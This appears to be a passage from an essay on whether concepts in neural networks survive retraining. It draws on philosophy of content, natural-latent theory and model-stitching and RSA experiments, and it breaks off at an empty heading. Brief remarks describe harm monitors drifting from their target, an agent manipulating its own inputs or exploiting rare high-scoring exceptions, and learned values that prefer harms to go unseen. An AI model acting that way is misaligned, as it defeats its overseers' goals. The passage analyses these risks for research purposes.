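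In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea explained content by combining how a system uses a state with the information the state carries. A system's *task functions* are outcomes that it reliably produces and that evolution, learning or its own survival has reinforced. An internal state may correlate with many conditions in the world. On this account, it represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system achieves those outcomes. Shea's earlier *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* developed Churchland's semantics into a theory of content for simple feedforward networks. Under the 2018 criterion, a direction would represent redness if redness explains why the network's choices earn reward, and ripeness if ripeness explains it. For a network trained only on tomatoes and cherries, both explanations may work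 equally well. Training it on examples with only one of the two properties would remove this indeterminacy, but in the frog's case the competing descriptions nearly always apply together.

A direction's use also affects how much of its content it can keep inside a larger network. Fodor and Lepore imagine a group of neurons whose state has the function of causing flight. If the group were transplanted into a larger brain with all the connections among its neurons intact, the same state might not cause flight.

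### Causal history and surroundings

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks exactly like Earth but has a compound called XYZ in its rivers and taps instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have been alike in every internal respect relevant to thought. Putnam concluded that their words "water" still referred to different liquids. This is the classic case for *externalism*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines as the view that the contents of our thoughts depend partly on the external world.

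PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching* describes a "slow switching" version of the thought experiment, in which someone moves Oscar from Earth to Twin Earth without his knowledge. Immediately after the move, his word "water" still refers to H₂O, but externalists often hold that after he has lived among XYZ for long enough, it comes to refer to XYZ, although he has noticed nothing. They disagree about what happens to the old concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* contrasts *conceptual replacement*, in which the new concept takes the place of the old one, with *conceptual addition*, in which Oscar keeps both but cannot distinguish them. Similarly, evidence that a network has acquired a new concept doesn't show whether it still has the old one.

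Internalists object that content depends only on what is inside the body. Oscar and his duplicate behave alike, so whatever explains their behaviour should be the same in both. A common reply is that there are two kinds of content: narrow content, which the duplicates share and which explains what they do, and wide content, which determines whether their beliefs are true.

Another objection is that if Oscar's concept can change without his noticing, it seems that he cannot know by reflection what he is thinking. Tyler Burge replied that the judgement "I am thinking that water is wet" uses the concept it is about, so it is true before and after the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* reports doubts about whether this is knowledge. If Oscar knew what he was thinking, he could apparently deduce that he was not thinking about the other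 liquid, but reflection alone does not seem enough to establish that. Similarly, a researcher who has only a network's weights and activations seems unable to tell from them which concept a direction stands for.

### Four cases and the verdicts

We can now apply the criteria to four changes in the fruit network.

The first case is a pure rotation, which changes no output. In the second, further training rewards picking red fruit, so redness replaces ripeness. In the third, the network stays frozen, but growers switch to a tomato that looks ripe weeks before it is. In the fourth, training leaves the ripeness direction and every score on it unchanged but alters the later layers, which now use that direction to classify fruit as red or not. Training rewards this use on tomatoes and cherries because those fruits are ripe exactly when they are red.

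| Criterion | Pure rotation | Ripe becomes red | Same network, new tomatoes | Same direction, new use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position among concepts | Same | Same on ordinary fruit | Same | Same |
| Information carried | Same | Different | Different | Same |
| Use by later layers | Same | Different | Same until new training | Different |
| History and surroundings | Same | Different in time | Different in time, if a frozen network can switch | Same |

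Similarity scores measure the first criterion, and by that measure every column has the same concept on ordinary fruit. For a rotation, this result is correct on any criterion. A new direction replaces the old one, but it carries the same information, has the same effect on the output and takes over the old direction's connections to fruit.

The second column depends on what the new training rewarded. Suppose it had still rewarded ripeness, and the network had gradually come to use redness as a shortcut. By the information criterion, the direction would still stand for redness. By a criterion based on use, it could stand for ripeness, and the blackberry's high score would be a mistake, because the network's choices earn reward when the fruit is ripe. Researchers might then agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the concept had changed.

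In the third column, position is the same because each photograph still produces the same activation. But the score no longer tracks ripeness, since the new tomatoes get high scores for weeks before they ripen. On Millikan's account, the readout still represents ripeness and is now often wrong. Externalists could expect its reference to shift eventually, but the analogy with Oscar is imperfect because he keeps drinking, describing and learning about the new liquid, whereas a frozen network learns nothing from the new tomatoes. One could say that its users complete the switch if they keep the network because it finds tomatoes that look ripe. A fixed factuality readout whose outputs reverse during a conversation poses a related problem, because the model's weights stay the same while its context changes.

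In the fourth column, a ripe green pear has a score of 2 before and after the change. That score was correct while the later layers used the direction to find ripe fruit. Now that they use it to find red fruit, the same score is an error on the third criterion, although no activation has changed at the layer containing the direction. If only some later layers switched to the new use, the direction could represent redness for those layers and ripeness for the rest.

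The criterion also determines what evidence to collect. Inputs on which the candidate concepts disagree test what information a direction carries. Finding out how later layers use the direction requires intervening on it. A criterion based on the network's history and surroundings requires records of its training data and of where it has been deployed, because these cannot be recovered from the activations.

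A developer who runs a monitor has good reason to choose information as the criterion. A harm monitor that no longer tracks harm has failed, whatever its history implies about its meaning. The developer can also avoid the problem of error by judging the monitor against the concept it was meant to track, which is a standard from outside the network. But when a proposal defines a system's goal by one of the system's own concepts, that concept itself has to determine what counts as a mistake, so the proposal needs a criterion that allows the network to misapply the concept.

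### Change of meaning or change of belief

Suppose ripe green pears score low on the "ripe" direction in an early version of the network and high in a later one. The network may have changed its belief about green pears, or the direction may now represent sweetness, which would be a change of concept. In 1951 W. V. Quine argued that philosophers had found no principled way to separate sentences that are true because of their meaning from sentences that are true because of how the world is. He also argued that we test our beliefs against experience together, so when a prediction fails we can keep any one of them by revising others. If Quine is right, no fact settles whether "ripe fruit is sweet" is part of the meaning of "ripe" or just something most people believe about ripe fruit.

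Fodor and Lepore show that the same problem arises in activation spaces. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has an axis that mine lacks, and geometry does not determine how many such differences there can be before we no longer share a concept of Nebraska. The problem is easy to see in neural networks, because training adjusts their weights without marking any of them as part of a definition.

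One reply tries to draw the line that Quine doubted. *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, by the philosopher David Lewis, recounts how Rudolf Carnap used a method of Frank Ramsey's to split a theory into a part about meaning and a part about the world. Let T(x) say that x is a property that fruit acquires as it matures and that makes it soft and sweet. The theory "T(ripeness)" then divides into two claims:

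∃x T(x), "some property does all this", and

∃x T(x) → T(ripeness), "if some property does all this, ripeness does".

The first is a claim about fruit that does not contain the word "ripeness", so someone who changes their mind about it has changed a belief. The second only tells us how to use the word, so someone who rejects it has changed the word's meaning.

We can make the split only after deciding which claims to include in T, and Quine's doubt applies to that decision. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing seems to settle which claims belong, so definitions of this kind are imprecise. He argues that the imprecision is normally harmless because the term's reference normally remains determinate. We could define ripeness by softness, by sweetness or by mature seeds and pick out the same property in most orchards. The reply is weakest on disagreement inputs,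 where researchers need it most, because the alternative definitions may pick out different fruit there. Researchers studying natural latents instead look for mathematical conditions, called mediation and redundancy, under which two models of the world must have variables that translate into each other.

Another reply relies on what a term refers to instead of what it means. In a paper on special relativity, Friedman contrasts the view that a term's meaning is its role in a theory with an approach that takes reference as the central notion. On the first view, any revision of the theory could change the meaning of all its terms, but if reference is central, people can revise their theory of ripeness extensively and still be talking about ripeness.

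We can distinguish a change of belief from a replacement in a readout only if the readout refers to something other than the set of inputs that score high, which requires one of the criteria that allow for error. Under the simplest version of the information criterion, any change in the pear's score changes what the readout tracks, so every change of belief is also a small change of referent. We can say that the early version was wrong about green pears only if something besides its scores made it a ripeness readout, such as the outcome its training rewarded or how later layers used it.

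Even if we accept Quine's doubt, some cases can be less uncertain than others. If only the scores for pears change, and they change after the network has trained on pears with correct ripeness labels, that is what we would expect if the network were learning about ripeness. If the scores for blackberries, pears and green grapes all change together, and the new scores follow the fruits' colour, redness alone explains the pattern. Neither pattern is proof, but we can prefer the simpler explanation without first finding a boundary between meaning and belief.

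### When one concept becomes two

So far the question has been whether the later direction represents the same concept or a different one. The history of physics suggests that some cases have no such answer. Special relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass m, which is the same for every observer, from its relativistic mass M, which grows with its speed v:

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, about 30 kilometres per second, the two differ by five parts in a billion, but at 60% of the speed of light M is 25% larger than m. Newtonian physicists used a single word, "mass". They said that mass does not depend on speed, which is true of rest mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass.

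In 1973 Hartry Field argued that no fact determines which of the two quantities Newtonians meant by "mass". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, the word partially referred to both quantities but did not determinately refer to either. In Field's account, a sentence is true if it is true under both readings, false if it is false under both, and has no definite truth value if it is true under only one. Most of what Newtonians said about the masses of cannonballs and planets is therefore still true or false, within the precision of their measurements.

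A readout that trained on tomatoes and cherries may be in the same position. "This tomato's high score is correct" is true whether the readout represents ripeness or redness, but the same sentence about a red, unripe blackberry may not be definitely true or false. If later training ties the direction to redness, it would be misleading to say that redness has replaced ripeness. Field calls it *denotational refinement* when a word comes to refer to fewer of the things it partially referred to before. Researchers should therefore run the disagreement inputs through the old checkpoint as well before calling a change a replacement. If the old readout scored green pears high and red, unripe blackberries low, it was already tracking ripeness rather than redness, at least by the information criterion. On a theory based on function, its content could still be indeterminate if its training never rewarded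 one answer over the other.

Partial reference also avoids a weakness in the idea that two concepts are similar to some degree. Fodor and Lepore point out that similarity is always similarity in some respect, and that the respect can matter. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to one without. If we say that a readout partially refers to ripeness and partially to redness, we name the two candidates and so identify the inputs on which its ambiguity matters.

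Votsis (2025), in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, treats the case of mass as a split, in which one concept becomes two. Concepts can also merge, as when Galileo combined Aristotle's natural and violent motion into a single concept of motion. Other concepts stay the same while the things they cover change. Ancient astronomers counted seven planets, including the Sun and the Moon. Modern astronomers removed those two and added Earth, Uranus and Neptune. Only five of the ten bodies appear on both lists, yet Votsis counts the modern concept as continuous with the ancient one. Ripeness and redness overlap far more and are still different concepts, so we can't tell from the amount of overlap alone whether a concept has survived.

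Votsis also describes concepts that turned out to refer to nothing. Physicists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric. They were wrong about the fluid but right that adding heat makes bodies expand, and modern physics kept this relation but replaced caloric with the energy of moving particles. A criterion based on position would count much of that change as continuity. Votsis thinks it is unclear whether a network's features can also refer to nothing, since features are measurable by definition. But they can *mistarget*, or measure something other than what the researcher intended, as when a "ripeness" readout measures redness.

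Based on this comparison, Votsis suggests adding "feature expansion" and "feature contraction" to machine learning's current methods for constructing features, which try to preserve the variance in the data. The new methods would systematically enlarge or shrink the set of things a feature applies to, as astronomers did with "planet". Votsis does not build such a method, and limits the comparison to input variables and features extracted from data because Votsis finds them easier to compare with concepts than neurons are. Applying the paper's lessons to directions inside a network therefore takes a further step. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) warns that single neurons often respond to mixtures of properties and that some parts of a network may have no meaning at all.

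If directions do behave like concepts in these respects, an alignment map can hide a split. Suppose the old network has one score for ripeness, and the new one has separate scores for softness (a) and sweetness (b), which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If the old score equals (a + b)/√2, the carried readout adds the two new scores with equal weights and reproduces the old score perfectly, so the result doesn't reveal the two new concepts. A researcher who instead looks for a single successor finds two candidates, each with a correlation of only 0.71 to the old score, and may wrongly conclude that the network has lost or replaced the concept.

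## Natural latents: when a translation between two world models exists

If an agent's goal refers to something in its model of the world, replacing the model can leave the goal undefined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model contains. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its classical model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which may not contain atoms as distinct objects, it can no longer tell which states satisfy the goal.

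De Blanc proposes a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent then applies its old goal to that distribution. The map runs from new to old, as the alignment map M does when it carries a readout. An alternative is to define the goal by the agent's sensory input, which stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent could manipulate its input instead.

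De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searched for maps between the old and new models that let each reproduce the other's predictions. The best result of ten runs matched each end to the same end in the other model and divided the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells, so the goal stayed at the right end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. The search also returns its best map even when the old goal has no real counterpart in the new model.

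In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that human values raise the same difficulty. Most of what we value is *latent variables*, such as other people's happiness, which a model infers instead of observing directly. Suppose an AI learns our values by asking us to rank pictures of possible worlds. We rank a world low if we see mass graves, so the AI may learn that we prefer killings to go unreported. We want people to be safe, not just to look safe, but "safe" is a variable in our model. The pointers problem is to identify which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to such a variable. For someone who values the happiness of ghosts, probably none do. "Tree" is more likely to have a corresponding variable, because examining one tree tells us about others, and an alien with a very different model could discover the same pattern.

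### Mediation and redundancy

The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which such a counterpart must exist. Suppose we observe each fruit's colour, softness, smell and sugar. Half the fruit is ripe, and each of these cues independently matches ripeness 90% of the time, so a ripe fruit is red with probability 0.9 and an unripe one with probability 0.1.

The first condition, *mediation*, is that the observed parts are independent of one another once we know the latent variable. For parts X₁, …, Xₙ and a latent Λ,

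P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

Ripeness satisfies this condition: 90% of ripe fruit smells ripe, whether it is soft or hard. Redness does not satisfy it, because softness still carries information about whether a red fruit is ripe. Among red fruit, 89% of the soft ones smell ripe, but only 50% of the hard ones do.

The second condition, *redundancy*, is that we can recover the latent when any one part is missing. If we withhold colour, a majority vote of the other three cues identifies ripeness correctly 97% of the time, but redness only 88% of the time. With more cues, the accuracy would approach 100% for ripeness but could never exceed 90% for redness, because even if we knew ripeness perfectly, one fruit in ten would have an unexpected colour.

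A comment on *Natural Latents: The Math* distinguishes this condition from the strongest one, which requires that we can recover the latent from any single part and yields much smaller errors. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses the strongest condition and measures failures by the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains when we know Xᵢ. Entropy is one bit for a fair coin flip and zero for a quantity we already know. A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy, exactly or with small errors.

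A single fruit cue leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about ripeness, so ripeness fails the strong condition badly. We can reduce the error by grouping observations, as Wentworth and Lorell do for a die of unknown bias. We learn little about the bias from one roll, but the first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of it, and the two batches are independent given the bias. Temperature is a natural latent of a gas at equilibrium for similar reasons. We can estimate it from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and chunks far enough apart are roughly independent given the temperature.

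### Why a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain two observations, X₁ and X₂, with a latent variable. It assumes they assign the same probabilities to every combination of the observations, and that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

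We can prove the "if" part for the exact case in four steps.

1. By redundancy, Alice can compute her latent from either observation alone, so it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Bob assigns the same probabilities to the observations, so f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) also holds in his model.
3. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and therefore f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too.
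4. These are two copies of one quantity. If it could still vary, seeing one copy would tell us about the other, and they would not be independent. The quantity is therefore constant for each value of Bob's latent, which means that Bob's latent determines it.

To prove the "only if" part, we use the fact that X₁ itself satisfies mediation, since knowing X₁ leaves no variation in it to correlate with X₂. Bob could therefore use X₁ as his latent. Alice's guarantee must cover this case, so X₁ must determine her latent. By the same argument, X₂ must also determine it, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

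The weaker form of redundancy gives the same result in the exact case if Bob's latent makes all the parts independent. With his latent fixed, each part can change on its own. Alice can compute her latent without that part, so changing the part does not affect her latent. Her latent therefore stays the same even if every part changes, one after another.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

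H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Here Λ_A and Λ_B are Alice's and Bob's latents, ε_med measures how far the observations are from independence given Bob's latent, and ε_red is the most uncertainty that either observation alone leaves about Alice's latent. Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then flips it 1,000 more times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, mostly from cases where the coin is nearly fair. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

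In the fruit example with two groups of two cues, each group leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about ripeness. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, the bound is 0.52 bits, which is poor because ripeness has only one bit of entropy. With ten cues in each group, the bound falls to about 0.005 bits.

The theorem gives a partial answer to de Blanc. If a goal refers to a natural latent of the old model, and the new model makes the same predictions about the relevant observations and explains their correlation, then a map exists from the new latent to the old one. The new latent may contain more detail, so one old variable can split into two new ones that together determine it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts are likely to survive in a future theory.

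The theorem also implies that two natural latents of the same observations determine each other, so they are the same variable up to relabelling, which may swap "ripe" with "unripe".

### The withheld-cue test

We can use redundancy to test whether a readout tracks ripeness or redness. We record the readout's score for each fruit, then use softness, smell and sugar, but not colour, to predict whether the score is high or low. We should succeed about 97% of the time if the readout tracks ripeness closely, but only about 88% if it tracks redness. The test requires measurements of the cues but no ripeness labels. We can repeat it with each cue withheld in turn, so we do not have to guess in advance which cue has replaced ripeness.

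For this version, the fruit must include exceptions such as ripe green pears, because if every fruit is red exactly when it is ripe, the other cues predict redness as well as they predict ripeness. We can avoid the need for exceptions by removing colour from the input and running the network again. In black-and-white photographs of tomatoes, a readout that responds only to colour can no longer separate ripe from unripe, while a readout that combines several cues may still do so. However, a readout could also fail because the network never saw such photographs in training, or succeed because the network inferred the missing colour from the visible texture.

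Redundancy alone also does not identify ripeness. Suppose ripeness has three grades: unripe, ripe and overripe. A readout of "overripe or not" could pass with any cue withheld, because it is a function of ripeness. But it would not satisfy mediation, because among fruit that is not overripe, soft fruit would still be more likely to smell ripe. We therefore have to check whether the cues remain correlated among fruit with the same score.

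### Models that keep learning

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observations. Further training usually changes a network's predictions. For example, a network that learns that green pears can be sweet assigns a new probability to the combination of green skin and high sugar.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, by the theory's proponents, shows that near-agreement between two models is not always enough for a translation to exist. In its example, a line carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, but gives a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ to the line being broken and the output being unrelated noise. Bob has the same two hypotheses with the probabilities reversed. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, since she can read it at either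 end. Bob's is empty, since in his model the two ends have almost nothing in common. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits.

Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. About a hundred observations that each double the odds of a broken line would turn Alice's model into Bob's. Even a fairly small update can therefore replace one natural latent with a completely different one.

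The post suggests three repairs. The theory could use a different measure of closeness, since Alice and Bob expect very different things. It could define latents relative to one true distribution that both agents try to learn. Or it could require the latents themselves to be robust to updates. For the third repair, the post constructs a latent by resampling each part of the data given the others. In the example, the two latents constructed this way still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. The post later adds a general bound for this construction, which it calls "mediocre" because the bound grows with the number of variables.

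Some commenters question whether the example shows a fault, because one compact experiment can decide between two theories of the brain, and researchers who read about it may rightly reorganise their concepts. Another commenter suggests that a realistic agent would keep separate latents for the two hypotheses and weigh them by their probabilities. This defends the theory as a description of good reasoning but does not help an agent whose goal refers to the variable that disappears.

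In practice, Alice and Bob need to agree only about the observations over which the latent is natural. A network may learn a lot about oranges without changing its predictions about tomatoes. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* also shows that if a latent is natural for a mixture of data sources, and remains so when their proportions change, it is approximately natural for each source. Its motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car. This result suggests repeating the withheld-cue test for ripeness with different proportions of tomatoes, pears and blackberries, because a readout of redness may pass the test when the mixture is nearly all tomatoes.

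### From a translation to a readout

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that some function translates Bob's latent into Alice's. That function may be highly nonlinear, so it need not be a rotation or correspond to any single direction. The theorem also doesn't cover the readout that a researcher has carried over. If the ripeness direction comes to encode redness and ripeness moves elsewhere in the network, the theorem can still hold while the carried-over readout tracks the wrong concept. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a similar gap in communication between agents, who must still do the "hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents.

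If the new network has lost ripeness altogether, one of the assumptions must fail. Either its predictions about the cues have changed, or its latent no longer explains why softness and smell go together. Researchers could look for the second failure by checking whether the cues remain correlated among fruits with similar activations. This check is weak at early layers because they may retain nearly all the detail in a photograph. Such a layer would determine ripeness in the same trivial sense that X₁ determines Alice's latent, even if the network had no concept of ripeness.

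Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect networks to represent natural latents explicitly. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the correlation between parts of the data, since every other variable that explains this correlation determines the latent. A system with limited capacity that predicts some observations from others should tend to compute it. It is also the largest variable that each part alone reveals, so a system that must cope with missing inputs should tend to track it.

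Wentworth and Lorell cite as evidence that concepts converge the fact that babies learn new words from a handful of examples and that engineers can often merge separately trained networks. Shared training data could also explain why the networks can be merged. The argument from limited capacity gives researchers a reason to look for a ripeness variable, but they still need to test the direction they find.

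### Concepts that fit the conditions loosely

Exact natural latents are rare. According to Wentworth and Lorell, two observations have one only if some quantity can be computed exactly from each of them and accounts for all of their correlation. In the fruit example, every combination of cues has nonzero probability, so only a constant can be computed exactly from softness alone and also from smell alone. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects" and therefore works out how small the mediation and redundancy errors can be together when the variables have a joint Gaussian distribution.

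*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates this difficulty to older work in information theory. One classical definition takes the largest variable we can compute exactly from each observation. The other takes the least information a variable must carry to explain the correlation between the observations. For softness and smell, the first gives 0 bits and the second 0.74 bits, while their mutual information, the usual measure of how much one tells us about the other, is 0.32 bits. If an exact natural latent existed, all three would be equal.

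Many things people value fit redundancy even less well than ripeness does. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of the happiness of people we will never meet, which our observations may tell us almost nothing about. In such cases mediation may hold while redundancy fails, so the theorem does not guarantee a translation.

One line of work weakens the requirement that the parts determine the latent. In a *stochastic* natural latent, each part may leave the latent uncertain, as long as the other parts add almost no information about it. In August 2025, the proponents published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". It was meant to prove that if two observations have a stochastic natural latent, they also have one that the observations nearly determine. A step in the proof was invalid, and the proponents posted a new proof in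 August 2026. Such a result would let the theory apply more widely, but it would guarantee only that some nearly determined latent exists, and that latent may omit part of what people care about.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* acknowledges that nearly all its everyday examples have complications, and similarly suggests that readers look for a natural latent that accounts for them. For instance, "ripe" might be replaced by a variable that also records the fruit's variety. This is a sensible way to improve a scientific model, but if the original concept defined a goal, someone still has to decide whether the new variable is what the goal was about.

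A small average error can also hide rare exceptions. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* counts one variable as approximately determining another if the remaining entropy, which is an average over cases, is near zero. If one fruit in a thousand is a green pear whose ripeness the new latent leaves completely open, and the latent determines the ripeness of all the others, the remaining entropy is only 0.001 bits. These exceptions would seldom affect a monitor that checks ordinary fruit, but an agent that searches for the highest-scoring fruit might find them.

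## Experiments in which the two concepts are known to differ

Researchers rarely know for certain which concept a direction in a trained network represents, so they cannot easily check a similarity score against the truth. They can instead create a known difference by training one network on images in which only colour predicts the label and another on images in which only shape does. If a similarity measure then gives the two networks a high score, it has missed that difference.

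### Joining a colour network to a shape network

*Model stitching* tests whether one network's later layers can work with another network's activations. A small trainable layer, the *stitch*, connects the first layers of network A, the *sender*, to the last layers of network B, the *receiver*. Both networks' weights stay fixed while the stitch trains on labelled examples. If the joined network classifies test images at least as accurately as the receiver does alone, researchers call the two networks compatible at that layer.

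Many researchers have taken compatibility as a sign that two networks capture similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this interpretation in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. Their stitch multiplies the numbers at each position in the image by the same matrix, with a normalising step before and after. After training, the stitch is a linear map with an offset, like the alignment maps that carry readouts.

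They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave each image a coloured background. In the correlated version, every digit has its own colour: zeros are on red, ones on green, and so on. Colour and shape then predict the label equally well, as redness and ripeness do for tomatoes. Three other versions controlled which cue a network could learn:

- random colours, with the digit as the label, so that only shape helps;
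- random digits, with the colour as the label, so that only colour helps;
- plain coloured backgrounds with no digit, again with the colour as the label.

The shape network alone classified 97.8% of the correlated test images correctly. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when the colour network was its sender and the two were joined before the first of the network's four main blocks. Accuracy was also 99.9% with a sender that had trained only on plain backgrounds. The colour network was compatible with the shape network at all five layers where Smith and colleagues joined them.

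The colour network did not need the digits' shapes for its task, but its training did not force it to discard them, so it may still have passed them on to the receiver. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They joined a sender trained on plain colours to a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitch on plain colours, with red counting as 0, green as 1 and so on. The joined network was 100% accurate at every layer, compared with the receiver's own baseline of 99.0% on greyscale digits.

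These two percentages come from different tasks, and telling ten colours apart is easier than reading handwriting, so comparing them does not show that the joined network is better at anything. No image contained a digit, so the sender had no information about digit shapes to pass on. In a check with one receiver, even a sender with random, untrained weights reached 100%.

Smith and colleagues then ran the experiment without a sender. For each of the ten classes, they picked a random point in the space of the shape network's activations, scattered 6,000 training samples around it, and trained a stitch to feed these samples into the network. The random clusters were also compatible. The experiment also worked with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This network classifies photographs with 76.1% accuracy. Its accuracy was 96.6% on noise clusters fed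 in before its third block and 100% at later entry points. Accuracy stayed below 5% at the first two blocks, though Smith and colleagues think training the stitch for longer might have improved it.

### Why separate clusters are enough

Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters with centres m₁, …, m₁₀, and the receiver gives the right answer for class k whenever its input is close to a point tₖ. The stitch then has to send each mₖ to tₖ. As in the earlier example of four fruits described by three unrelated numbers, a linear map with an offset can send the ten centres to any targets if the centres are in general position, which takes only nine dimensions. If the clusters are tight enough, the samples around each centre also land close to its target, so the 60,000 training samples constrain the map little more than ten points would.

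Testing on held-out data does not reveal the problem. A new sample from the red cluster lies close to the old ones, so the map sends it to the same place.

The argument does not require clusters when the stitch is placed just before the receiver's final layer. That layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with one row per class. If the rows are linearly independent, then for any matrix B of class weights there is a stitch S with WS = B. Training the stitch is therefore equivalent to training a new linear classifier on the sender's activations. If it succeeds, we learn that a linear classifier can separate the classes in those activations, but we learn nothing about the receiver.

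Smith and colleagues checked the explanation by widening the noise clusters. As the radius grew from 0.5 to 1.0, one digit network's accuracy on the noise fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The same network scored 98% on real digits, so they could make random noise look more or less compatible than the original by adjusting its spread.

In another experiment, researchers cut a digit network in two and rejoined the halves with a stitching layer trained on shifted labels, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. When the cut was in the later layers, the rejoined network matched the original's accuracy. The compatibility test did not detect that the stitch had connected each digit's representation to a different digit's.

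Fitting the alignment map without labels would avoid that mistake, because the fit pairs the two networks' activations for the same input. When the networks are identical, the best map is therefore the identity. But pairing does not help when the two cues always occur together. If every zero is on a red background, the map pairs the colour network's "red" cluster with the shape network's "zero" cluster, and a readout for zeros becomes a readout for red.

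Outside such controlled cases, the evidence is weaker. Smith and colleagues joined the early layers of an ImageNet network to a network that classifies birdsong recordings from their spectrograms. On photographs from ten classes, the combined network reached 88.4% when the two were joined just before the final layer, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on its own task. When they were joined at earlier layers, it fell short. Smith and colleagues offer this only as supporting evidence, since nobody knows exactly which patterns the two networks use.

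Failed stitches are also hard to interpret. One network was trained on photographs with scrambled textures, which forces it to rely more on shape. As a sender to the ImageNet network, it reached at most 49.2%, compared with the ImageNet network's baseline of 76.1%. In the opposite direction, stitching succeeded from the third block on. Smith and colleagues suggest that the shape-based network separated its classes less well. Training may also have failed to find a suitable map that existed.

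### One pixel that imitates a photograph

The stitch is trained on labels, so it has more freedom than a score computed directly from two sets of activations. But these scores also fail in similar experiments. Neuroscientists often compare networks with brains using *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which, like Laakso and Cottrell's measure, correlates the two systems' tables of distances between inputs.

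Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one network on the ordinary photographs and others on copies with a single added pixel whose position indicated the class. The networks trained with the pixel classified images perfectly when it was present and at about chance level when it was absent, so they relied on it entirely. The network trained on ordinary photographs was equally accurate with or without the pixel.

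In one version, the experimenters arranged the pixel positions to follow the ordinary network's geometry, so that classes close together in its activations had pixels close together in the image. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between this pixel network and the ordinary one was close to the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to that geometry or reversed it. On images without the pixel, the score was low for every arrangement, so the same two networks could look almost identical or quite different depending on the test images.

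The arrangement is contrived, because the experimenters copied it from the network they wanted to match. Dujmović and colleagues addressed this with recordings of human visual cortex and a set of images sorted into a hierarchy: animate or inanimate, then human or animal, then face or body. This time they used only the hierarchy, not the recordings, to place the pixels. The network that relied on these pixels matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images. The match was significantly worse for a network that relied on randomly placed pixels.

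Many real cues follow such hierarchies. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses texture can have a similar table of distances to one that uses shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that misleading RSA scores are probable, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not establish whether confounds of this kind explain any published match between networks and brains. Finding out would require identifying the confound in each case. A later paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), recommends manipulating the images to remove such confounds.

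### Attempts to correct the scores

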